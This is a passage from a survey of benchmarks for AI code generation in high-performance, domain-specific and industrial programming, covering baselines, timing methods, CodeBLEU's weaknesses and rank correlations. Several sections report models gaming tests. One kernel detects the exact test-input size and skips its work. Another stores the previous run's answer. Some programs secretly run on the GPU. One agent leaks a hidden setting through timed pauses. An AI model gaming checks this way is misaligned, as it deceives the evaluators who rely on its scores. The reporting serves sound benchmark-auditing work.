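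Hardware matters too, since a change that helps on one machine may not help on another. Budanaz and colleagues also cite an audit of GSO and SWE-Perf, two suites in which agents must speed up real software. When the auditors re-ran the human-written reference solutions, the speed gain held up in 39 of 102 GSO tasks and 11 of 140 SWE-Perf tasks.

KernelBench had two problems that make speed scores misleading even when the timing is perfect. Its baselines could be slower than what people really use, and generated programs could be fast because they skipped the work.

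### How a 1.43-fold speedup became a slowdown

*KernelBench* (2025), by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, tests whether models can write fast GPU kernels, the short routines that do the heavy computation in larger programs. In each of its 250 tasks, a model receives PyTorch code and must write a faster kernel that does the same thing. The tasks include 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The main metric is the share of kernels that are correct and run faster than PyTorch by more than a chosen factor. The models tested in 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks.

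Later models seemed to do much better. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one. Under KernelBench's original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. All averages here are geometric means over the tasks a model solved. Zhang and colleagues then made two corrections.

Zhang and colleagues first turned on a mode called TF32 in the PyTorch baseline, because users can turn it on themselves with one line of code. Recent Nvidia GPUs have units called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices very quickly, but PyTorch doesn't use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless TF32 is on. TF32 rounds the inputs slightly and can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. Suppose PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds by default and 2 with TF32. A generated kernel that uses TF32 and also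 takes 2 milliseconds would have a speedup of 4 over the default, but it would be no faster than the new baseline.

The other correction concerned the tests, whose inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1. One task asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no effect on the test inputs. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the exact dimensions of the test data, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it untouched. This passed the tests with a speedup of 374. The kernel computed ReLU properly for inputs of any other size, so testing it on other sizes would not have revealed this. Zhang and colleagues kept the size and multiplied the values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative inputs exposed the trick.

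At least one kernel failed the new tests because of numerical error rather than cheating. It computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can lose most of the accurate digits. The kernel's errors were negligible on the original inputs but large on the scaled ones.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. On chains of operations, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the new baseline lowered it to 0.90. A few cheats can cause a drop like the one from 1.37 to 1.17. Replacing a speedup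 of 1 with one of 374 raises the geometric mean of 100 tasks by about 6%, so three such kernels would be enough.

The corrected figure also has problems, and some of them make the models look worse than they are. The new PyTorch baseline uses TF32, which rounds numbers, so kernels that keep full precision are at a disadvantage. In one task, GPT-5.5 merged four steps that follow a matrix multiplication, and its kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes up most of the running time, so merging the other steps saves little. That explains a small gain but not a fivefold slowdown, which probably happened because the kernel did its multiplication at full precision while PyTorch used TF32.

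When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations and 1.12 times on complete networks. The models can therefore write kernels that beat a well-configured baseline, at least in some settings.

Other problems still inflate the models' scores. The baseline does not use PyTorch's own compiler, which merges operations automatically and would have been harder to beat. Budanaz and colleagues also found 14 KernelBench tasks where a kernel that ignores its input passes even the stricter tests.

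### How HPCAgent-Bench times programs

Budanaz and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, released HPCAgent-Bench in October 2026. Its 722 kernels consist of 262 small loops that test one parallel programming problem each, 179 kernels from scientific computing (including weather models and plasma physics) and 281 machine learning operations and networks. The team adapted 494 kernels from existing suites and added 228 new ones. They wrote each kernel once in NumPy, and their software translated it into C and Fortran.

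An agent receives the kernel's source code and rewrites it to run faster. In the recommended setup, it can have its drafts timed as often as it likes but submits only one answer. A separate program, the judge, grades the answer in several steps:

1. It creates new inputs from a secret random seed, which differs from the seed it uses for the drafts. The agent never sees either set of inputs.
2. It compares the outputs with those of the reference. Whole numbers must match exactly. Decimal numbers can differ slightly, because a parallel program may add numbers in another order and round them differently.
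3. It runs the answer and the baseline five times on each of four inputs, after a warm-up run, and divides the baseline's median time by the answer's.
4. It applies a statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, to check whether one set of times is reliably lower than the other. If not, the speedup for that input counts as 1.
5. It takes the geometric mean of the four speedups.

If an answer has speedups of 4, 4, 2 and 1.1, and the last is within the noise and so counts as 1, its score is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 2 × 1, or about 2.4.

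The precautions were necessary. When Budanaz and colleagues used fixed inputs as an experiment, one agent's program for adding up a list scored 5,309 by storing the answer from the previous run, but it scored only 20 on new inputs. The judge's device check flagged two programs in the CPU category that secretly ran on the GPU. To find a hidden setting that determined the best algorithm, another agent submitted drafts that paused for a time calculated from that setting, so that it could work out the value from the reported speedup. This didn't improve its final grade, which used different inputs.

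### Which agents it tested and how they did

Budanaz and colleagues tested the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B, mostly in the Claude Code harness and on AMD chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. They tested no proprietary models, so the results don't show what the strongest agents can do.

The table gives average speedups on 40 of the small loops. The GPU programs use HIP, as in ParEval, or Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels.

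| Author of the code | Processor | GPU, HIP | GPU, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.2 | 52.6 | 43.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 3.5 | 44.5 | 30.4 |
| OSS-120B | 2.6 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Human experts | – | – | 36.5 |

The baseline always ran on the CPU, so much of a GPU speedup comes from the hardware. The experts' Triton code is a better comparison. Qwen's average speedup is higher than the experts', but each average includes only the kernels that were solved, and Qwen and the experts solved different sets.

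The agents also beat automatic parallelisers, which convert serial code to parallel code by fixed rules. On kernels the parallelisers could handle, the agents' programs averaged 2.4 to 3.0 times the speed of Pluto's programs on the CPU and 2.3 to 5.0 times the speed of PPCG's on the GPU.

The same agent can produce very different programs from one attempt to the next. Qwen tried one text-search kernel 20 times, and its speedups ranged from 0.5 to about 100. Some attempts used the textbook algorithm, which was no faster than the baseline, while others ran a much better algorithm on many threads. Careful timing cannot remove this variation. Most comparisons in the study used one attempt per kernel on at most 40 kernels, and Budanaz and colleagues estimate that this can detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times.

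Of 48 comparisons that varied the agents' setup, six showed a significant change in speed. Agents that could not have their drafts timed wrote programs that ran at 0.88 times the speed of those written by agents that could. When the task came as a code repository with a bug report, as in SWE-bench, Kimi's programs ran at 0.78 times their usual speed, but the average over the three models was 0.94, which is within the noise. A guide to the programming language made no practical difference.

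To test whether the gains depended on the hardware, Budanaz and colleagues re-timed the programs on an Nvidia machine. Of the programs without device-specific code, 93% to 99% were still correct, and the kernels with the largest speedups were mostly the same (rank correlation at least 0.84). But 29% of the C programs used instructions found only on the original type of processor. If these count as failures, about 70% of the C programs worked on both machines.

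### Vector instructions and less common chips

*SimdBench* tests the use of vector (SIMD) instructions, which also let programs run in parallel, but inside a single processor core. Programmers use these instructions by calling special functions whose names differ between chips. For example, the function that adds two sets of decimal numbers is `_mm256_add_ps` on an Intel processor and `vaddq_f32` on an ARM one.

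SimdBench has 136 tasks, some new and some from HumanEval, each in versions for five sets of vector instructions. Its harness checks the output of the model's code against that of an ordinary loop on random inputs, then times both on large amounts of data. All 18 models did worse on vector code than on ordinary code for the same tasks. The best, DeepSeek-R1, had an average pass@5 of 75.44% in 2025. With the older and more common instruction sets (SSE, AVX and Neon), the main failures were logic errors. With the two newer ones, SVE and RVV, the main failure was using names that did not exist, so the code would not compile.

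*CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure on supercomputer chips. Models write 106 routines from BLAS, a standard set of matrix and vector operations, for ordinary x86 processors and for Kunpeng, a Chinese processor based on ARM. Another 20 kernels have versions for both Kunpeng and the processor of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, where one main core directs 64 smaller ones. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct for five of the nine models.

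| Model | BLAS, x86 | BLAS, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Sunway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 67% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 49% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | 14% | 22% |

Li and colleagues report that all models did substantially worse on Kunpeng than on x86, but this is not true of the two Opus models. The drop on Sunway is clearer, because the 20 kernels are the same on both chips. Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that little public code exists for Sunway, but the chip's unusual design probably makes it harder for people to program too. On Kunpeng, a typical failure was an invented function, such as "svcmul_f64_z", which follows ARM's naming pattern but does not exist.

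CodegenBench also shows how much speed scores depend on the baseline. On the BLAS routines, where the baselines are libraries that experts have tuned for years, 52% of Opus 4.7's correct x86 programs were faster than the baseline. On the 20 Sunway kernels, where the baseline is plain unoptimised code, 90% of its correct programs were faster. The Sunway figure is higher because the baseline is easier to beat, not because Opus is better at writing fast code for Sunway.

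*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends KernelBench to 285 tasks and three kinds of hardware (Nvidia GPUs, Huawei's AI chips and Google's AI chips). The seven models tested did worse on chips with less public code, but including an example kernel of the same type in the prompt helped. Results also varied a lot by type of operation. On Nvidia GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 solved over 80% of the activation functions (simple operations such as ReLU) but none of the convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, although KernelBench puts both in the same difficulty level. The speedups may be unreliable because MultiKernelBench reuses KernelBench's tasks and has no hidden inputs, so shortcuts like the ReLU kernel might pass.

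### Code for several GPUs

Large AI models run on many GPUs at once, and the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 tasks in programming these exchanges. Some require a transfer between two GPUs, and others require a collective operation, such as adding up numbers held by all of them. Experts wrote the reference solutions or adapted them from widely used software. A program counts as competitive if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the reference's speed. The last column of the table gives the average speed of the correct programs relative to the reference.

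| Model | Correct | Competitive | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7% | 15.8% | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.8% | 12.9% | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest relative speed because it solved more of the hard tasks, some of them slowly. Weaker models failed those tasks, so the tasks don't count toward their averages. Ma and colleagues therefore rank models by the share of correct programs multiplied by relative speed, which gives 0.467 for GPT-5.5 and 0.197 for DeepSeek.

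Many failures came from unfamiliar libraries. One task needs two kernels of under ten lines in ThunderKittens, a specialised GPU library, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 solved it. The other models got names or types wrong. Other failures were parallel programming mistakes. In a task that every model failed, one group of threads has to wait for data from a second group. In GPT-5.5's program, the first group started waiting before the second had sent anything, and the program hung.

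These scores come from single attempts. Ma and colleagues also gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about as much money per task as GPT-5.5 had cost ($1.91), which was enough for several rounds of feedback with error messages and timings. Their shares of correct solutions rose to 61.4% and 66.3%, and their programs became slightly faster than the experts' on average. GPT-5.5 had no retries, so this doesn't show that the cheaper models are better. DeepSeek's share doubled to 41.6% after five rounds, but it still solved none of the tasks in MSCCL++, another specialised library. Error messages can reveal that a function does not exist without giving the right name.

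Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 problems from real software, in which the model must replace PyTorch's standard communication calls with a custom kernel. The best model solved fewer than a third, although a few generated kernels were faster than any public version. *ParallelKernelBench* points out that the usual way of finding a GPU program's bottleneck compares computation with memory access, so it misses time spent on communication.

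HPCAgent-Bench reports a more encouraging result for communication code. Its agents wrote versions of 20 machine learning models that run on up to 16 GPUs across four machines. With a page of hints about the communication library, Qwen produced 11 answers that worked at every scale, and eight of them ran faster than PyTorch's distributed version on 16 GPUs. The other two language models' answers reached 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed.

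### Whether message passing is still harder

In ParEval's 2024 results, shared-memory code in OpenMP was among the easiest for models to write, and message-passing code in MPI was among the hardest. Models probably still write correct OpenMP code more often than correct MPI code, but none of these newer suites tests this directly by giving 2026 models the same problems in both. PCEBench, a 2025 suite that Li and colleagues cite, still found MPI harder.

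The closest evidence for 2026 comes from GPU code. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for 98.4% of the KernelBench tasks, which use one GPU, and for 57.4% of the CommBench tasks, most of which use several. The gap is partly due to differences between the benchmarks other than the number of GPUs. GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each KernelBench task and one at each CommBench task, and the tasks themselves differ.

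CommBench's results by library suggest that a model's familiarity with a library matters as much as message passing itself. DeepSeek solved all four tasks that used NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, but none in the three most specialised libraries. The perfect score is weak evidence because it covers so few tasks. MPI is a decades-old standard with a lot of public code, so a model that handles NCCL well may find MPI easier than CommBench's average suggests.

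The old ranking of parallel code by difficulty is less useful for speed. Cheng and colleagues' agents wrote only shared-memory code or its equivalent, supposedly the easy kind, and most of it ran no faster than the serial version, but Qwen's code for 16 GPUs often beat PyTorch's. Job size probably explains much of the difference, because a large neural network gives each GPU plenty of work between messages, while a list of 10,000 numbers barely occupies one thread.

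## Suites that test several domains at once

The specialised suites differ in their prompts, their grading and the models they tested, so a score of 20% in data science can't be compared directly with one of 50% in parallel computing. A suite that covers several domains should avoid this problem, because the same models attempt every part under the same rules. Five such suites are DomainEval, BigCodeBench and DomainCodeBench, all from 2024, and IndustryCode and FrontierCS 2, both from 2026. Models often score far higher in one domain than in another, but the tasks can also differ between domains in difficulty, number and clarity.

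### From 82% in computation to 33% in cryptography

Zhu and colleagues built DomainEval with a program that starts from a project's tests. It finds Python functions with "test" in their names and an assertion (a line that checks a result) in their code, and looks up which other functions they call. It keeps the called functions that run successfully and are 3 to 100 lines long. The language model Qwen2-72B writes a description of each one. The model being tested receives this description and the surrounding code with the function's body removed. The 2,454 tasks have 5,892 tests, or about 2.4 each.

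The table gives pass@1 scores for the average of 12 models, for the best model (GPT-4o-mini) and for the weakest (Llama-2-13b-chat).

| Domain | Tasks | Average | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 82.4% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Networking | 256 | 61.6% | 70.3% | 53.1% |
| Basic operations | 107 | 59.3% | 69.2% | 44.9% |
| Visualisation | 186 | 46.7% | 59.7% | 34.9% |
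| System tasks | 100 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Cryptography | 100 | 33.1% | 43.0% | 12.0% |

All 12 models scored highest on computation and lowest on system tasks and cryptography. Because every model shows this pattern, it may come from the tasks as much as from the models. Nobody has measured how people do on the same functions, so it is unclear whether the models are weak at cryptography or the cryptography tasks are simply harder. Length does not explain the pattern, because the computation functions are the longest, averaging 63 lines with their context, compared with 34 to 42 lines in the other domains.

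Llama-2-13b-chat scored 80.9% on computation, 9.5 points behind GPT-4o-mini, but trailed it by 31 points on cryptography. Many of the computation tasks must therefore be easy, or so common in public code that even a weak model was trained on them.

Computation supplies 69% of the tasks, so the overall score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. Zhu and colleagues weight every domain equally, which gives GPT-4o-mini 63.9%. Weighting every task equally gives 81.5%, but that figure mostly measures computation and does not show that the model failed more than half of the cryptography tasks.

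Zhu and colleagues also gave each model five attempts. The average score rose from 53.4% to 59.6%, but the gap between computation and cryptography only fell from 49.4 points to 48.3. Their sampling setting allowed little randomness, so the five programs were probably often similar, and more varied attempts might have helped more.

To protect the computer that runs the tests, a safety filter also discards any function that contains one of 36 strings, including "open(", ".read(" and "os.path.". Opening files and handling their paths are ordinary parts of system programming, so the 100 remaining system tasks give an incomplete picture of the domain.

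### The conflict over cryptography

One cryptography task asks for a function that breaks an RSA key. RSA is an encryption method whose public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who also knows the private key can recover the primes. The two keys together reveal the value of (p − 1)(q − 1), from which a program can work out

p + q = N + 1 − (p − 1)(q − 1)

(p − q)² = (p + q)² − 4N

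If N is 3,233 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 3,120, then p + q is 114 and (p − q)² is 12,996 − 12,932 = 64. The difference between the primes is 8, so they are 61 and 53.

GPT-4o-mini took the square root by raising the number to the power 0.5. This works for 64, but Python first converts the number to a floating-point value, which cannot exceed about 10³⁰⁸. Real RSA numbers usually have more than 600 digits, so the program crashed. Python's "math.isqrt" function finds the exact whole-number root of a number of any size.

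Zhu and colleagues treat the crash as a gap in domain knowledge, because the model's code did not allow for how large the numbers in cryptography are. That is fair, but the limit on floating-point values is general Python knowledge. A failure from the system domain is harder to interpret. The function has to read the output of the Linux command "free", which reports memory use, and the wording of that output changes with the computer's language setting. GPT-4o-mini's code did not handle this, and all 12 models failed the task. When every model fails, the task description may have left out a requirement that only the original developer knew.

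By contrast, Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, who introduced BigCodeBench in 2024, found that cryptography was one of the models' strengths. BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks use 139 libraries, according to Zheng and colleagues. DomainEval took its domains from BigCodeBench, so both suites use the same label for cryptography.

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by the kind of code each suite requires. BigCodeBench's tasks involve calling library functions, while DomainEval's involve writing the code inside such functions. For example, computing a file's SHA-256 fingerprint with Python's standard library takes a line or two. Writing SHA-256 from scratch takes dozens of lines of exact bit operations, and one wrong constant makes every result wrong.

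This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models both versions of the same tasks. The two suites also differ in their prompts and in the functions they cover. The BigCodeBench result is probably more relevant to most programmers, because security experts advise against writing one's own encryption code. The DomainEval result matters more to people who build or attack cryptographic libraries.

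### A score that runs no code

For DomainCodeBench, Zheng and colleagues hand-picked 200 functions from each of 12 application fields, leaving out general algorithms found in web or robotics projects. Annotators wrote new descriptions for all 2,400 tasks to keep models from matching them to text seen in training. The tasks cover 15 programming languages, and CodeBLEU scores the solutions without running them.

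Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, defined the score as a weighted combination of four parts, each from 0 to 100:

- BLEU, the overlap of short word sequences
- a second overlap score in which the language's keywords, such as "return", count five times as much as other words
- the share of the reference's syntax structure that the other program reproduces, ignoring names
- the share of the reference's data flow (which values each variable depends on) that the other program reproduces

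"CodeBLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Code Synthesis" works through a short Java function in which the model used the wrong number type, referred to a variable that did not exist and left out the closing bracket. The four components of its CodeBLEU score were 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, which average 69.73. The program would not compile, yet it scored higher than the best average in DomainCodeBench, 52.75. In another example, a correct program that differed from the reference only in the name of one variable scored 88.04 out of 100 in the paper's text and 83.97 in a figure.

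In a third example, the function should return the average of a list but returns a different variable. It still gets a BLEU score of 95.47 and a syntax score of 100. The data-flow part is meant to catch this mistake, but when all parts are weighted equally, it can lower the total score by at most 25 points.

Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU did. Later studies were less favourable. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared developers' ratings of programs from several models with six automatic scores, including CodeBLEU. None of the six could reliably identify the better of two models if their scores differed by less than five points on a set of Python one-liners, or less than two points on a set of classes for a card game. ChrF, a simple count of shared character sequences, did better than CodeBLEU.

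*CodeScore* (2023) reports that match-based scores such as CodeBLEU correlate only weakly with whether a program for an APPS problem is correct. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, argue that such scores cannot adequately show whether code works, and their own suite of 355 Python functions runs each program against tests instead. On this evidence, CodeBLEU can help show which of two models is better when they are far apart, but it is a poor guide to whether a given program works.

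Zheng and colleagues make some comparisons that their scores cannot support. They note that only one model exceeds 50 in any domain, and conclude that models do much worse on application code than on general code. But a CodeBLEU score of 46, which measures similarity to reference code, cannot be compared directly with a HumanEval pass rate of 83.5%. They also report that models do better in blockchain development, with an average of 45.2, than in web development, with 33.9. That may be because blockchain code is more repetitive, which would make it easier to produce code similar to the reference.

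### How far the rankings differ from HumanEval

Zheng and colleagues base their main claim on comparing models within a domain, which is a better use of CodeBLEU. They tested ten models and concluded that the best models on general benchmarks are not consistently the best in application domains. For example, GPT-4 led on HumanEval by 31 points, but DeepSeekCoder-33B beat it in ten of the 12 domains.

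Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The table shows this calculation for data analysis, using the scores that Zheng and colleagues published.

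| Model | HumanEval | Rank | Data analysis (CodeBLEU) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.5% | 1 | 39.02 | 2 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.4% | 2 | 37.80 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 50.6% | 3 | 39.65 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 45.1% | 4.5 | 36.03 | 6 | 2.25 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.1% | 4.5 | 37.06 | 4 | 0.25 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42.7% | 6 | 36.04 | 5 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.6% | 7 | 33.34 | 9 | 4 |
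| StarCoder | 34.8% | 8.5 | 34.10 | 7.5 | 1 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 34.8% | 8.5 | 34.10 | 7.5 | 1 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.1% | 10 | 31.97 | 10 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 15.5, so the correlation is 1 − 93/990, or about 0.91. (The formula is slightly inexact when models tie, but the error here is less than 0.01.) The same calculation for every domain gives the following figures, with and without GPT-4.

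| Domain | All ten models | Without GPT-4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 0.91 | 0.90 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Distributed systems | 0.90 | 0.91 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Desktop software | 0.82 | 0.87 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Enterprise software | 0.79 | 0.91 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Mobile | 0.79 | 0.72 | GPT-4 |
| Connected devices | 0.78 | 0.95 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Robotics | 0.78 | 0.88 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
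| Blockchain | 0.75 | 0.84 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Web | 0.70 | 0.88 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Deep learning | 0.64 | 0.74 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Cloud services | 0.62 | 0.95 | DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| Games | 0.39 | 0.17 | GPT-4 |

The rankings differ less than claimed. The median correlation is 0.78, and it rises to 0.88 without GPT-4, which accounts for much of the disagreement. The same model also leads in 10 of the 12 domains, so the results give little reason to choose a different model for each field.

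GPT-4's low scores may come from the scoring method, which rewards resemblance to the original code. A model can lose points for a correct function that has extra checks or different names. A weaker model would gain points if it continued code in the project's style or had memorised the project. Zheng and colleagues took the functions from public GitHub projects and acknowledge that the models may have trained on them. Only running the programs could show whether GPT-4 really wrote worse code than the other models.

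Some of the other changes in rank are too small to mean much. Zheng and colleagues point out that CodeLlama-34B beats DeepSeekCoder-33B on HumanEval but trails it in all domains except mobile development. CodeLlama-34B's lead on HumanEval is 1.8 points, or three problems, and DeepSeekCoder-33B's lead in distributed systems is 0.13 points. In deep learning, 43 of the 45 pairs of models are less than five points apart, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov found differences that small unreliable for one-liners. DomainCodeBench averages three runs over 200 longer functions in each domain, so smaller differences may be reliable on it.

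Games have the lowest correlation, but six of the ten models scored between 35.4 and 36.4 there, and their order is close to random. One difference between game engines is large enough to be real. On Unreal Engine tasks, the four StarCoder models scored between 40 and 42, and CodeLlama-34B scored 26.8. On Unity tasks, CodeLlama-34B scored 40.6, and the StarCoder models scored between 28.8 and 34.9. An average for games hides this difference, which would matter to a developer who works with one engine.

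### What went wrong, and how much context helped

Zheng and colleagues had five experienced programmers read the models' answers and record the causes of errors. They drew up the categories from a random 10% of the answers, then applied the categories to every answer. A program's errors can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the project's own functions and rules | Domain | 97% |
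| Does not know or misuses the field's libraries | Domain | 77% |
| Does not know the field's usual algorithms or procedures | Domain | 66% |
| Misunderstands the request | General | 50% |
| Writes poorly in a rare programming language | General | 2% |

The most common cause of failure is labelled domain-specific, but it has more to do with missing information about a project's code than with knowledge of the field. In one case from accounting software, GPT-4 had to check that each company has only one account of a certain type. The prompt did not mention `read_group`, the project's function for querying its database, and GPT-4 looked for the accounts in a variable that did not exist.

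A blockchain example is better evidence of missing domain knowledge. The task was to send a transaction to a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain with its own address. GPT-4's code was nearly identical to the original, but it addressed the transaction to the sender instead of the contract. The example also shows the weakness of CodeBLEU, since a program with one wrong argument would score close to 100.

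Zheng and colleagues then added three kinds of context to the prompts of the nine open models: the library functions the task needs, the project's own functions it depends on, and similar code from elsewhere in the project. The richest combination raised scores by a relative 38.17% on average, from about 38 to 53 points.

The gain is larger than a developer could expect, because Zheng and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit and took the lists of library and project functions from the reference solution. Someone writing a new function has no reference solution, although a tool that searches the project might find many of the same functions.

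Similar code helped most, adding about 10 points by itself, compared with about 5 for the project functions and about 3.5 for the library functions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use a library even when they know which functions to call, and learn more from an example. The scoring method could also explain the result, because code from the same project tends to share names, layout and conventions with the reference solution, and copying these raises CodeBLEU whether or not the program works.

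### Newer models on industrial code

*IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 125 problems from fields such as finance, mining and aerospace. The problems come from private code that professionals use at work. To guard against memorisation, Zeng and colleagues rewrote this material and made it harder. Each problem is split into parts, 579 in total, and a model sees its own earlier code when it writes the next part. The languages are Python, C++, MATLAB and Stata, a statistics language popular with economists. Unlike DomainCodeBench, the suite runs the programs, and a language model judges the few answers that numerical tests cannot check.

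On average, the models solved 62.35% of sub-problems in finance and business, 59.18% in information technology and 33.50% in semiconductors. Individual models varied even more. GPT-5.2 solved 82.4% in aerospace but about 32% in semiconductors, where Claude and Qwen3-Max both solved about 60%. On optimisation problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79%, Qwen3-Max about 50% and GPT-5.2 about 42%.

The leading models of late 2025 still scored much higher in some domains than in others, but the size of these gaps is very uncertain because the suite is small. It has four semiconductor problems and two aerospace problems, with four or five sub-problems each on average. GPT-5.2's 50-point gap is therefore based on about 20 semiconductor sub-problems and about ten aerospace ones.

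The suite's semiconductor problems are in C++, in which GPT-5.2 solved 67.9% of sub-problems overall. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low semiconductor scores to hardware languages such as Verilog, in which many operations happen at once and models trained on ordinary code make mistakes. This cannot be the reason, because the suite contains no Verilog.

The extra difficulty may also vary between domains. One task requires a convolution, a standard operation in image processing, but adds several unusual requirements, including a method of adding numbers that tracks rounding errors. Some descriptions are incomplete. A sub-problem from control engineering requires "fractional-order smoothing with an adaptive window" without defining the window, but its test requires exactly 1.2973, 1.3333 and 1.3694. A model that used another reasonable window would fail, as an agent did on DA-Code when the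 task did not specify rounding.

The main causes of failure were invalid syntax (32.8%), misunderstanding the question (30.2%) and inventing functions or facts (19.6%). Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can reason well but have seen too little specialised code. This could explain invented functions and syntax errors in a less common language like Stata. Misunderstood questions could equally come from descriptions like the one about smoothing.

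Another weakness of the suite is that its overall scores weight the four languages equally. The Stata percentages are consistent with a test set of only six sub-problems, so a single one would move a model's overall score by about 4.2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 68.1%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 63.4%, and nearly all of that lead comes from a single Stata sub-problem.

### FrontierCS 2 and the strongest agents

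*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder suite that tests the strongest models of late 2026. It takes published computer science papers with public code and deletes the part of each program that contains the paper's new idea. An agent receives the rest of the program and has five hours to write a replacement. The agent can submit versions as often as the task allows and receives a score for each, but never sees the deleted code or the final tests. It passes only if its last version beats the original code on every measure, such as speed or accuracy, and on every final test.

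Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks. The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and all of them failed the same 16 tasks. The standard is strict. On a task about generating video faster, GPT-6 Astra's program failed because the image quality fell short in two clips, even though it was faster than the paper's program on every clip and its output was closer on average to that of the full, slower method.

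The tasks cover 13 domains, but Mang and colleagues give no pass rates by domain, and the numbers are too small for them to mean much:

| Domain | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Databases | 9 |
| Machine learning | 9 |
| Machine learning systems | 6 |
| High-performance computing | 4 |
| Programming languages | 4 |
| Computer architecture | 3 |
| Cryptography | 3 |
| Networks | 3 |
| Robotics | 2 |
| Security | 2 |
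| Bioinformatics | 1 |
| Software engineering | 1 |
| Theory | 1 |

The only bioinformatics task is to speed up Edlib, a program that compares DNA sequences, and this is closer to the work in the HPC suites than to a biologist's analysis. Each agent attempted each task once, so its pass rate in bioinformatics could only be 0% or 100%.

One cryptography task suggests that models have improved at cryptography since DomainEval. It involves private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. The agent has to make each lookup smaller and faster than in the authors' version, and most of the 12 agents passed. Muse Wonder, Meta's model, noticed that every reply carried a check value for each group of entries, although the user needed only one of these values. It replaced them all with two checksums, a technique that some disk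 arrays use to recover lost data. Models wrote this kind of new cryptographic code badly in 2024, but one task cannot show that the weakness has gone.

FrontierCS 2's tasks varied more in difficulty than its agents did in ability, so any score for a domain would depend heavily on which tasks were chosen. Mang and colleagues are holding back more than 100 further tasks. If these are spread evenly across domains, the full set would have about 11 tasks per domain, few enough that chance alone could easily shift a pass rate by 15 points.

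## How a domain gap is measured and where the suites agree

A model may score lower in one domain than in another because it is less skilled there, or because the tasks are harder, the prompts longer or the tests faulty. It may also have memorised answers in the stronger domain, or understand the weaker domain but not know a particular library. Researchers have measured domain gaps in five main ways, which differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

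### Five measures

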